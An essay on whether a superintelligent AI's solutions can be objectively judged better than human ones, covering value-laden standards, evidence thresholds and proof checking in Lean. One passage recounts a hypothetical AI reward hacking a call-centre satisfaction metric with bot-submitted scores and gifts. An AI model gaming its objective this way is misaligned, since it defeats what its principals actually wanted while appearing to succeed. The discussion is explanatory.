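# Whether superintelligent solutions can be judged better or worse than human ones, and what values have to do with it

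## What it means to judge a superintelligent solution

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, in their entry on the word for the Alignment Forum (an AI safety research website), quote his 1997 wording, which includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom writes "virtually all domains of interest" instead. Many people expect such an intellect to find better solutions than humans can, such as better medicines, tax codes and ways to cool the planet. Whether they are right depends partly on what "better" means, and people do not all mean the same thing by it.

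A solution here is a proposed answer, design or plan for dealing with a stated problem. The evaluator is the person, group or system that judges it. The evaluator uses a standard, which is a set of criteria, or requirements, such as cost and safety, with their relative weights. The choice of standard depends on values, which are the things a person or group considers worth having or respecting. Two people can know the same facts about a pension reform and still rank it differently, because one cares more about security in old age and the other about low taxes.

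American official documents now use the word "superintelligence" in another sense. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The order kept the existing legal definition of AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*) and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one. The existing definition covers any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards objectives that humans have set (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The puzzle of how to judge work better than our own arises only for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

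AI already produces solutions that specialists had looked for and not found. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, attributed the result to the help of "an alien mind that we don't understand".

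A proof is easier to judge than a tax code because mathematicians largely agree on what a proof has to do, while people have no such agreement about tax codes.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

The claim that an AI's plan is better than the human one raises three questions: whether there is a fact about which plan is better, whether a human could tell, and whether people would agree. People often treat these as one question, but the answers can differ.

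The engineers of a coastal town that floods might propose a sea wall, while an AI system proposes a restored marsh with tidal gates. The town council has already decided that the better of two equally priced plans is the one under which fewer people drown over the next hundred years. If three people would drown with the marsh and eleven with the wall, then the marsh is in fact better by the council's standard. But no human can tell that it is, because the case for the marsh rests on a simulation of tides and silt that no human can follow.

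If one hydrologist spends a year studying the simulation and comes to understand it fully, then a human can judge the solution after all. The town may still be evenly divided, because half the residents have never met her and trust concrete structures.

Or change the plans so that they save the same number of lives at the same price and differ only in how the shore looks. Everyone in town likes the marsh. If looks are a matter of taste, no fact makes the marsh the better plan, and the agreement is complete all the same. (Anyone who thinks beauty is a matter of fact can swap in the colour of the railings.)

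People can tell which plan is better only if there is a fact about which is better. Agreement can be evidence of that fact when the people who agree have checked separately, which is probably why people so easily confuse agreement that a plan is better with the plan being better. Agreement is much weaker evidence when people share the same tastes or read the same newspaper. So a poll showing that most people prefer the machine's plan does not by itself establish that the plan is better, and experts' failure to understand the plan does not make it worse.

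The flood case also took the council's standard as given. Philosophers have long disputed whether there is a fact about which standard the council *ought* to have chosen. Moral realism, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* calls its traditional robust version, is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. Moral antirealism is the view that there are no such truths. A realist and an antirealist would get the same totals when counting the drowned, but they would disagree about whether the council could be mistaken, independently of anyone's attitudes, in caring about that total above everything else.

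### Socher on what "solved" means

In a January 2026 essay, *Before superintelligent AI can solve major challenges*, Richard Socher argued that people have to agree on what it means to solve a problem before a superintelligent AI can solve it for them. He wrote the essay for the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political and business leaders.

Socher has a financial stake in the technology he describes. He signed the essay as co-founder and chief executive of You.com, an AI search company, and by December 2026 he was also heading Recursive, a $4.65 billion startup working on AI that improves itself (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*). He also uses "superintelligent" more loosely than Bostrom does, for systems that repeatedly improve themselves and take on complex, open-ended problems. Such a system could still be worse than people at many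 things. I don't think his financial stake or his looser definition weakens the argument, which applies to any system capable enough to carry out large instructions.

Socher's main example is an order to "grow the economy and solve economic inequality". The order doesn't specify whether to equalize incomes, opportunities, or outcomes in a few chosen respects, whether some inequality should remain so that people still have a reason to innovate, or whether slower growth is acceptable if it reduces inequality. In an invented example, one plan raises the average income of the poorest fifth from $20,000 to $26,000 and that of the richest fifth from $200,000 to $300,000. Another raises the poorest fifth to $23,000 and leaves the richest where they were. The poorest earn more under the first plan, but it also widens the gap. Even if a superintelligence could forecast both results exactly, it could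 not tell from the order which plan to choose.

A precise order can fail too. Socher imagines a company that tells an AI to maximise customer satisfaction scores at its call centre. The AI might have a million bots submit top scores, or attach a $10,000 gift to every failed order. The scores would rise, but the company would gain nothing it wanted. AI researchers call this reward hacking. Socher sees the same danger in his own earlier research, which used AI to design tax policies that would maximise equality multiplied by productivity.

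People also disagree about who should set AI's objectives. Socher writes that nations have different values, and that people within one country disagree over whether to prioritize growth or happiness, liberty or security. Some want a worldwide consensus on objectives before anyone deploys powerful AI, while others would let objectives emerge from competition, or leave them to voters, experts or markets. Socher would regulate AI industry by industry, where it touches people's lives, and would train "reward engineers" to turn human values into exact specifications. These proposals leave part of his question unanswered, because inequality isn't confined to one industry and someone must still decide whose values the reward engineers specify.

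Socher mostly treats the problem as a lack of agreement. Agreement would help, since a divided public cannot give a clear order, but a whole population can agree on a target and later regret it. When Socher warns of outcomes that "objectively achieve your goal" and yet miss what you meant, "objectively" means only that the AI hit the stated target. Whether the target was good is a separate question, and a unanimous vote would not settle it for a realist.

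People may also think they agree when they don't. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) call this the Illusion of Consensus, in which people share a term and assume that they share a goal. They were writing about "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), roughly a machine with human-level ability in all areas, but their point applies equally to "solving inequality".

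### Is "intelligence" a neutral measure?

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that whether a system is smarter than any human cannot be neatly separated from questions about values. They consider intelligence what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. To call a remark cruel, for example, is to describe what it does to someone and also to condemn it. Similarly, to call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it. Anyone who measures intelligence must therefore choose which behaviours count and how much, and observation alone cannot settle that choice because it depends on what people think is worth doing. Any claim that a machine exceeds human intelligence depends on the same choice.

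Rival definitions of AGI reflect different views of which abilities matter. In its charter, OpenAI describes systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives other kinds of work less weight. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which a machine has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak wanted a machine that could walk into an average American home and make coffee. A system could pass one of these tests and fail another. In 2023 the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had already achieved "the most important parts" of AGI, while granting that the models were weak at arithmetic and at sticking to facts. A reader who considered those two abilities the most important could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence.

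The definitions also differ over which humans the machine has to beat. Most AI tests score a single model on its own, much as an IQ test scores a single person. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that Bostrom thinks the comparison should also include humanity's combined intellectual capability, which is a far higher standard. A tax plan might be better than anything one economist could draw up but worse than what a finance ministry and a parliament would arrive at after a few decades of trial and error.

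Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter made the best-known attempt to get human preferences out of the measure. In 2007 they defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that generates the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, and according to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of reference machine can make any agent optimal. The agents' behaviour alone therefore cannot determine the ranking. This does not prove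 that the formula hides an ethical view, since choosing a reference machine is hardly a moral decision. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make the ethical charge separately, listing this "universal intelligence" among proposals that treat a goal as purely technical and leave its social assumptions unexamined.

*From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) accepts that every definition of AGI embeds values, but proposes five conditions on a system's architecture that it presents as value-free. Whether a system keeps one shared internal representation for different kinds of input, for instance, does seem to be a question of fact, just as it is a question of fact whether a program won a game of chess. Values enter when someone decides that these facts, and not others, count as intelligence.

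*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that the value-laden view offers no threshold, so nobody can use it to check whether a particular system has reached AGI. This is a real problem for regulators, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

Bostrom's definition may supply the best reply. If a system outdoes the best humans at every ability anyone cares about, it comes out ahead however people weight those abilities. His phrase "practically every field" comes close to that, but "practically" allows exceptions, and an exception could be the ability that a given problem needs. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and treats general intelligence as an evaluation of how a system behaves in a context, so nobody can assess its worth in the abstract. On that view, success in number theory is weak evidence of how well a system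 would handle pensions.

The ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing is the most awkward candidate for an exception. Much of AI research leaves this ability out of intelligence, which it treats as a means to whatever ends an agent has. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the instrumentality thesis. Bostrom's example is a machine whose only final goal is to fill the world with as many paperclips as possible. Its plans could be brilliant even though the goal is worthless. Yet Bostrom's 1997 definition of superintelligence includes "general wisdom", which on most readings involves some sense of what is worth wanting. One person may therefore call a system superintelligent because it is extremely good at achieving its goals, while another means that it can also judge which goals are worth pursuing. Only the second meaning gives a reason to let the system decide, for example, what a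 tax code is for.

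## Better by which standard

Whoever decides what a tax code is for, whether a parliament or a machine, is choosing a standard for tax codes. For solutions in general, the argument that the ranking depends on values runs:

1. To call one solution better than another is to rank the two by a standard.
2. Different standards can rank the same two solutions differently.
3. Facts about the solutions do not settle which standard to use.
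4. Choosing a standard expresses values.

Therefore, which solution ranks as better depends on values.

The argument mostly holds up, but the last two steps need qualifying, and the conclusion is weaker than many people take it to be.

### Is anything simply good?

The idea that "better" always involves a standard draws heavily on the grammar of "good". In *Good and Evil* (1956), the British philosopher Peter Geach compared a red car with a good car. If you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, you can combine your reports to establish that it is a red car. You couldn't establish that it is a good car by combining one person's report that it is good with another's that it is a car. "Good" works more like "big", since a big flea is not a big animal. Geach concluded that a thing can only be a good or bad *something*, and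 that what it takes to be good depends on the kind of thing it is.

Some of Geach's contemporaries at Oxford thought that if the requirements vary this much, people must use "good" mainly to commend things rather than to describe them. Geach answered by comparing "good" to squaring. You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but the square of 7 is still 49 whatever anyone feels about it. Similarly, a good knife and a good stomach have little in common, but once we know what kind of thing something is, whether it is good doesn't depend on taste. A person can call a man a good burglar without recommending burglary, and someone bored by cricket can still say what makes a good batting wicket.

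Geach thought that some words, such as "event", meant too little to supply a standard of goodness. Caesar's murder was a bad thing to happen to a living organism and a good fate for a man who wanted people to worship him as a god, but Geach saw no sense in asking whether it was a good *event*. "Solution" falls somewhere between "car" and "event", because the word supplies no standard by itself but the problem it refers to may supply one. Hearing that a machine has found a better solution therefore tells us almost nothing unless we know the problem.

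The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson reached a similar view. According to Lenman's *Thomson on goodness* (2018), she held that nothing is good without qualification, only good in some way, such as good at football or at baking. J. L. Mackie, also a philosopher, referred to standards more explicitly. According to Ridge's *Reinventing Ethics* (2020), Mackie took "good" to mean "such as to satisfy requirements (etc.) of the kind in question". These requirements can come from desires, interests or institutions. Listeners work out from context which ones the speaker has in mind.

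Stephen Finlay's *Confusion of Tongues* (2014) relates goodness to ends. According to a review in The Philosophers' Magazine, "good" in his account means roughly "with such properties as conduce to conversationally salient ends", that is, the ends the speakers have in view. The review also gives a probabilistic version, in which good things make the end more likely. If the end is to keep a town dry for fifty years, a plan with a 90% chance of doing so is better than one with an 80% chance.

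People rarely mention the end or the standard because, as *The Error in the Error Theory* (Finlay, 2008) explains, they can usually assume their listeners share it. A rugby captain instructing the team during a match does not begin each instruction with "if you want us to score a try", because the whole team wants that. People who call an AI's plan better usually leave out the standard too, but their listeners may not share it.

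This account has trouble explaining disagreement. If one councillor means that the marsh is better by her standard, and another means that the sea wall is better by his, they have not contradicted each other, though they seem to be arguing. The philosopher Richard Joyce has pressed this objection against relational accounts of morality. Finlay replies that a speaker who leaves the standard out is talking as if the listener already accepted it, and so demands that the listener accept it. On this view, the councillors disagree about what to care about. That seems to describe many council meetings, where people must choose one thing to build. It fits less well with people who insist that they are arguing about a truth, and Finlay has to say that such people misunderstand their own words.

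G. E. Moore gave the main rival view in *Principia Ethica* (1903), arguing that goodness is a simple property that nobody can define or observe with the senses. On his view, a state of affairs can be good outright, as a ball can be round, without being good for some purpose. Geach complained that nobody had ever explained what such a "non-natural" property was supposed to be.

Moore's later defenders reply that Geach's examples show only that "good" *usually* needs a noun. A famous chef is famous as a chef, but a person can also be simply famous. Thomson answered that being simply famous means being well known, while nobody can say what being simply good is. But nobody has defined truth or existence in other terms either, and few people conclude that those words are meaningless. Even if the English word "good" had no such standalone sense, philosophers could invent a word that did. The defenders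 seem to have the stronger argument, because the grammar of an adjective is poor evidence about which properties exist. Even *In Defense of an End-Relational Account of Goodness* (Coffey 2014), which argues for a view like Finlay's, treats plain goodness as the orthodox answer.

If Moore was right, a government comparing two pension reforms would look for the one that brings about more goodness. That is itself a standard, though it would be the correct one. The government would also still have to work out how much goodness there is in security, leisure and an extra £50 a month. So a follower of Moore can accept that ranking two solutions requires a standard, but will object to the later claim that no fact settles which standard to use.

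### When standards disagree

Hardly anyone denies that standards can disagree. They can do so even when they contain exactly the same criteria, because the weights may differ.

A city redrawing its bus routes might have two plans to choose from. Under plan A, the average trip takes 24 minutes and 4,000 residents have no stop within walking distance. Under plan B, the average trip takes 29 minutes and 300 residents have no stop within walking distance. Someone who considers each thousand residents without a nearby stop as bad as one extra minute on the average trip scores plan A at 28 and plan B at 29.3, where lower is better, and so prefers A. Someone who considers them as bad as two extra minutes scores the plans at 32 and 29.6, and so prefers B. The ranking flips at about 1.35 minutes per thousand residents.

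Sometimes no such conflict arises. If an AI finds a plan with an average trip of 23 minutes and 200 stranded residents, it beats both of the others on both criteria. One solution dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The AI's plan therefore ranks first under any standard that consists of these two criteria and gives some weight to each. A superintelligence might well find dominant plans often, and then people with very different priorities could all agree that it had outdone the human planners.

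But a system that can find that plan can probably find others near it, such as one with an average trip of 21 minutes and 2,000 stranded residents. If every thousand stranded residents add one minute to the penalty, the new plan is better, with a penalty of 23 against 23.2. If they add two minutes, it is worse, with 25 against 23.4. The citizens who agreed that the machine was better than the planners now disagree about which of its plans to adopt, even though its greater ability has given them better options.

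### Does the problem come with a standard?

The bus forecasts give minutes and numbers of residents, but not how to weigh one against the other. This is the simplest reason to think that facts about the solutions don't settle which standard to use.

An obvious objection is that a solution is meant to solve a particular problem, and that purpose tells us how to judge it. Geach made a similar point about the hygrometer, an instrument that measures humidity. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't know what "hygrometer" means, and so can't know what "good hygrometer" means. By the same reasoning, someone who understands what a bus network is for already has a standard for judging one, without consulting anyone's values.

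Knowing what something is for rules out many standards for judging it. For example, anyone who understands what buses are for wouldn't rank routes by how pleasant their names sound. In chess, or in checking a proof, the purpose settles the standard almost completely, but most purposes leave more open. A hygrometer is for measuring humidity, and buyers who all understand that can still disagree about which one is better. If one model is accurate to within one percentage point and costs $400, and another is accurate to within four points and costs $15, a museum with old paintings would buy the expensive one and a family with a damp cellar would buy the cheap one.

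A purpose also has to come from someone. One resident thinks the buses are there to get commuters to work quickly, and another thinks they are there so that people without cars can reach a hospital. If the transport department writes "reduce average journey time" at the top of its instructions to an AI, the problem comes with a standard only because the department put it there. Even an agreed purpose leaves open whether anyone ought to pursue it. We can know what makes a good thumbscrew, for example, without thinking that anyone should use one.

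Geach himself did not think that every standard was optional in this way. He argued that people can live without wanting a hygrometer but can't avoid choosing how to act, so calling something a good or bad *human action* matters to everyone, whatever else they want. Adopting a bus plan is a human action, so on this view a standard applies to the city whether or not it has chosen one. Geach admitted that it was difficult to derive an account of good human action from a description of human beings. He thought it could be done, but didn't try to do it in that paper. Until someone does, his view gives the city a reason to look for such a standard but doesn't help the city find it.

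A moral realist can raise a different objection. If there are moral facts, one of them might be that stranding a thousand people is worse than adding two minutes to everyone's trip, which would settle the matter. The third step of the argument should therefore say only that the *non-moral* facts about the solutions, such as their costs and travel times, do not settle which standard to use. Followers of Moore can accept this version. Some realists still can't, because they think moral facts are a kind of natural fact, much as being water is a matter of chemistry. They would say that a complete description of the two plans and their effects already includes the answer. But they then have to show which part is the moral part, and people who weigh travel times and access differently will probably disagree about that too.

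### Using a standard without believing in it

Choosing a standard also doesn't always express the values of the person choosing it. A civil servant may score bus plans with the weights that the law prescribes while thinking those weights foolish. Geach imagined a commando leader who wants good burglars for a special job. Mackie, as Ridge explains, separated two ways of talking about an institution's requirements. A sociologist can report from outside what a society's morality demands without endorsing any of it, while a member who speaks from inside also endorses those demands.

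An AI system could take the sociologist's position and rank the two bus plans under fifty different sets of weights. The resulting table would be purely factual. Values enter when the city builds one of the networks, though they may not be the values of the official who signs the contract. She may only be deferring to the legislators who wrote the weights into law, although she presumably thinks officials should obey the law. The argument therefore supports a slightly narrower conclusion, that the ranking people act on depends on values, either their own or those of whoever set the standard.

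### Relative and still objective

Many people hear "it depends on your values" as "there is no right answer". Finlay's comparison with motion shows why this doesn't follow.

Motion is always relative to something. Finlay imagines an ancient mariner watching two ships, one at anchor and one adrift. The mariner says that the anchored ship has stayed still and the drifting one has moved. Even if he believes in absolute motion, and so is wrong about physics, what he says is true relative to the surface of the earth. Relative to the drifting ship, the anchored ship has moved. Neither description depends on anyone's feelings, and any two observers who use the same frame of reference and measure carefully will agree on each ship's speed.

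Finlay uses the comparison to argue against the error theory, the view that ordinary moral claims are false because they assume an authority that nothing has. The comparison also shows how a ranking can be relative to a standard and still be true or false. Mackie, the best-known error theorist, agreed on this point. Finlay quotes a passage from Mackie's 1977 book *Ethics*, which says that once people have a sufficiently definite standard, how well something measures up to it is "an objective matter, a matter of truth and falsehood". Ridge quotes Mackie's example of a court that convicts someone it knows to be innocent. The verdict is unjust by the standard of the law, and a person can say so without believing in objective values.

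The comparison also helps explain why people overlook their own standards. Finlay repeats a story from the philosopher George Santayana about a German woman who said that the English call a certain thing bread and the French call it *pain*, but it really is *Brod*. If everyone you know uses the same standard, you can easily fail to notice that you are using one. An engineer who has spent thirty years minimising cost may believe that the cheaper of two safe bridges is simply better.

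Still, standards differ from frames of reference. Joyce points out that people went on talking about motion much as before when they learned that it was relative, but he thinks moral talk loses its point if moral requirements have no authority over people who don't already care about them. Finlay disagrees, because most moral talk takes place among people who share their basic concerns. There is also a practical difference, since a physicist can convert a speed from one frame to another without losing anything, but once a city has built plan A, people whose standard favored plan B have to live with the result.

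Saying that a ranking depends on values is therefore different from saying that it is subjective. A ranking is subjective if its truth depends on how the judge feels about the things being ranked. Once the city has settled on two minutes per thousand residents, plan B is better than plan A, even if the mayor hates plan B. Realists and antirealists disagree about whether the choice of two minutes is itself subjective, and the argument does not settle that question.

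The choice of standard need not be arbitrary either, because people can have reasons for it. The city could have plenty of reasons for its weights. It might have measured how far people over eighty can comfortably walk, or looked at what it has spent on access in the past. *Ethics* (2025), an online summary of Mackie's book, makes the same point about sport, saying that even someone who denies objective values can see that it would be silly to judge a diving contest by how high the competitors can jump.

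Some verdicts are still wrong. A third bus plan with an average trip of 31 minutes and 5,000 stranded residents is worse than both A and B however anyone weighs the two criteria. Someone who forecasts the journey times or adds up the penalties incorrectly has also made a mistake, whatever their values.

Matthew Chrisman raises a worry, though, in a review of Finlay's *Confusion of Tongues*. Finlay says that what someone ought to do is, roughly, what is most probable assuming that a certain end comes about. Chrisman asks what happens when the action is its own end. Assuming that Max counts blades of grass, it is certain that he does, so "Max ought to count blades of grass for its own sake" seems to be true. Chrisman suggests that Finlay could reply that we reject such a claim because we don't share the preference behind it, but he is not sure that this works.

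Every solution, however bad, is the best one by some standard, even if that standard is just how closely a solution resembles it. So we learn nothing from hearing that a solution is "better by some standard." A company that says its AI has found a better bus network has to name the standard, and riders need some reason to care about that standard.

### How much evidence is enough

Values also matter when everyone ranks the outcomes the same way. Suppose everyone agrees on what a plan should achieve and that it would be better than the alternatives if it worked. They aren't certain it will work, so someone has to decide how sure to be before going ahead.

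The classic treatment is Richard Rudner's *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how high a probability Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever framed the question that way.

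Rudner gave no formula, but it is easy to work one out for a simple case. Say that adopting a plan gains B if it succeeds and loses L if it fails, with both in the same units, and that not adopting it leaves everything as it was. If the probability of success is p, the expected gain from adopting is

pB − (1 − p)L

This is greater than zero only when

p > L / (B + L)

If success gains 1 and failure loses 9, the plan is worth adopting only when the probability of success exceeds 0.90. If failure loses 99, the probability must exceed 0.99.

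Suppose an AI proposes a new way to run a city's water treatment, and everyone accepts that it has a 95% chance of working. One councillor thinks a failure would be nine times as bad as a success would be good. Her expected gain is 0.95 − (0.05 × 9), or 0.50, so she votes for it. Her colleague thinks a failure would be ninety-nine times as bad, perhaps because he gives more weight to the few people contaminated water might kill. His expected gain is 0.95 − (0.05 × 99), or −4, so he votes against it. They have the same evidence and the same idea of success, and neither has made a mistake in reasoning.

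Better technology can sometimes end this kind of disagreement. If the AI raises the plan's chance of success to 99.5%, the plan meets both councillors' thresholds and both can vote for it. The AI could also reduce the harm a failure would cause. But it can't work out from the chemistry how many cheaper water bills would make up for one death.

Higher thresholds also take more trials to check. Suppose that a system's proposals succeed or fail independently, each with the same probability. If the first 29 all succeed, a statistician can reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that the success rate is 90% or lower. Rejecting a rate of 99% or lower takes 299 successes in a row. The 5% level is also a choice, about how often to risk rejecting a true hypothesis, and Rudner quotes a statistics textbook that says there is "nothing sacred" about it.

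The formula leaves out the loss that doing nothing causes in many real cases. If that loss is C, the threshold falls to (L − C)/(B + L). With B = 1, L = 9 and C = 4, that is 0.50 instead of 0.90. This is why a patient who will otherwise die may reasonably agree to a treatment that usually fails. The formula also assumes that people should maximise expected gain, which not everyone accepts. Someone who considers a particular loss infinitely bad will reject every plan that risks it, unless doing nothing risks it too, in which case the formula gives no answer.

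Caring about a loss does not change the evidence. The colleague who fears contaminated water has a reason to demand more proof, but not to believe the plan is less likely to work. If he lowered his estimate from 95% to 80% because the thought of failure upset him, he would be making a mistake. An engineer who raised her estimate because the plan would make her famous would be making the same mistake.

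Many of Rudner's critics thought that scientists could avoid these value judgments. A scientist can report that a hypothesis has a probability of 95% and leave others to decide whether to act on it. Rudner replied that the scientist has then accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 95%, and so has had to decide that the evidence for it was strong enough. This reply is not very convincing. Being 95% confident is a state of mind, and a person can be that confident without first accepting a theory about how confident to be. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks that the critics were right about Rudner's argument but that his conclusion is still true of scientists who advise governments, for practical reasons related to the form in which they have to report their results.

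In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Heather Douglas describes how philosophers in the 1930s and 1940s tried to keep values out. They separated how scientists come up with an idea from how they justify it, and reserved justification for reason and evidence. Douglas writes that values could not be completely excluded even from justification. In the water plan, for example, before the AI can report a figure of 95%, someone has to decide how many failures to simulate, whether to include a once-in-500-years flood, and when to stop testing. The sensible answers depend partly on how much harm a failure would do.

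Rudner did not think any of this made science less objective, so long as scientists were open about it. He wanted them to state their value judgments, because they could not control the ones they made without noticing. An AI system could be this open fairly easily. It could give the council its estimate of 95%, list the risks it had left out, and let each councillor supply a value for L. If it reports only that the council should adopt the plan, it has already used some value for L, and the councillors cannot tell whether they would have chosen the same one.

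## Problems that come with their own test

Problems that come with their own test make the best case for the idea that a machine's solution can be objectively better than a human one. In chess, checkmate wins, both sides accept the rules before the first move, and anyone who knows how the pieces move can see that the king has no escape. Someone who loses to a computer doesn't have to ask how much weight it put on a failure, as the councillors did with the AI in the last example. Proofs, computer programs and forecasts also come with tests, though some of these tests are better than others.

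### Why checking is easier than finding

Most people need a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. Once someone suggests 83 and 97, a single multiplication confirms the answer. Whoever checks it doesn't have to trust the person who suggested the numbers or know how they found them.

Chess can work the same way. Suppose an engine, which is a program that plays chess, announces that White can force checkmate in three moves. A player who can't see the mate can still confirm it:

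1. Play the engine's first move.
2. Try every legal reply that Black has.
3. After each reply, play the engine's next move, and again try everything Black can do.
4. See whether the engine's third move gives checkmate every time.

The engine has already chosen White's moves, so checking the mate only means going through Black's two replies. If each side always has 30 legal moves, that makes 30 × 30 = 900 lines of play, which take two and a half hours at ten seconds a line. Someone looking for the mate by trying everything would also have to go through White's 30 options on each of three moves. That makes 30⁵, or about 24 million lines, which would take nearly eight years without a break.

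This works only for short mates, and most of an engine's moves don't force mate at all. An engine may push a pawn because it slightly improves its chances thirty moves later, and no human can check that by hand. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* (2025) that the result of a chess game is easier to evaluate than the strength of one move. A spectator can establish that the engine is the stronger player by counting its wins, even if they can't judge any of its moves. The count is a reason to think a given move is probably good, but it doesn't confirm that it is.

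### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians can leave long checks to a computer. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant in which people write exact definitions, statements and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person could do this checking in theory, but there are usually far too many steps.

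A formal proof begins with the statement to be proved, followed by the steps. The proof checker Lean accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, the definitions or something already proved, and it rejects the proof if any step fails. Checking the steps takes no insight, although choosing them did. A proof can also cite results from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. So a person who can read the statement and trusts the checker can find out that a theorem is true without being able to follow the proof, let alone discover it.

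Checking that a formal statement means what was intended is harder than it sounds. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. The version looks right, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean would reject any proof of it. But if someone accidentally wrote a statement that was easier to prove than the intended one, Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

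Sometimes the formal statement isn't meant to match the advertised theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an internal model. According to Xena, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and in about 38 of those cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The checks still seem worth having, since OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

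The mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem because Lean accepted it is basically an appeal to authority. Friedman believes such theorems, but would not claim to *know* them before studying the proofs. This seems right, and Lean has had at least one bug that affected its soundness. But other people can test this authority by running the same proof through checkers that different programmers wrote.

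### Two proofs from autumn 2026

In November the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomials whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) gives this example:

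f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

Flipping bit 4 always changes f by 0.5, while flipping bit 3 changes it by only 0.1, so bit 4 has much more influence. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that some bit always has a fair amount of influence, at least a fixed power of v/d, where v measures how much the polynomial varies and d is its degree (2 in the example). This bound does not depend on the number of bits. PSI's system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, and Lean accepted it.

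The check establishes that claim about polynomials. Aaronson and Ambainis had separately shown that if the claim was true, a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions about random inputs could not get by with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary one, except on a small fraction of inputs. Some people read far more into the result. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told 137,000 followers that "the dream of quantum supremacy is dead". Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, replied that the theorem rules out one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had never expected to exist, and doesn't affect the famous quantum method for factoring large numbers.

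Aaronson had not yet understood the proof when he wrote this. He believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone through and understood it.

The second result concerns the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays in place, so the rotation maps that smaller space into itself. Mathematicians wanted to know whether something similar is true of every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. A bounded linear operator is a rule for moving points that keeps straight lines straight and limits how far it stretches anything. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which proves that the answer is no. The paper constructs an operator that maps no closed subspace into itself except the zero point and the whole space.

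In January 2013, Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes, but they withdrew it after a gap turned up within days (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?*, 2026). Lean rejects proofs with gaps of that kind. Claude's formal proof has no missing steps and uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

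The check establishes that such an operator exists, but not that the Lean statement matches the paper's. Anthropic acknowledges in its own files that no machine compares the two, so a person has to. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports one such comparison, along with a rebuild of the proof that passed three separate checkers. The audit confirmed that the statement is about Hilbert spaces and not just Banach spaces, which are more general. Mathematicians have had counterexamples in Banach spaces since the 1980s, so a proof about those would have been correct but not new.

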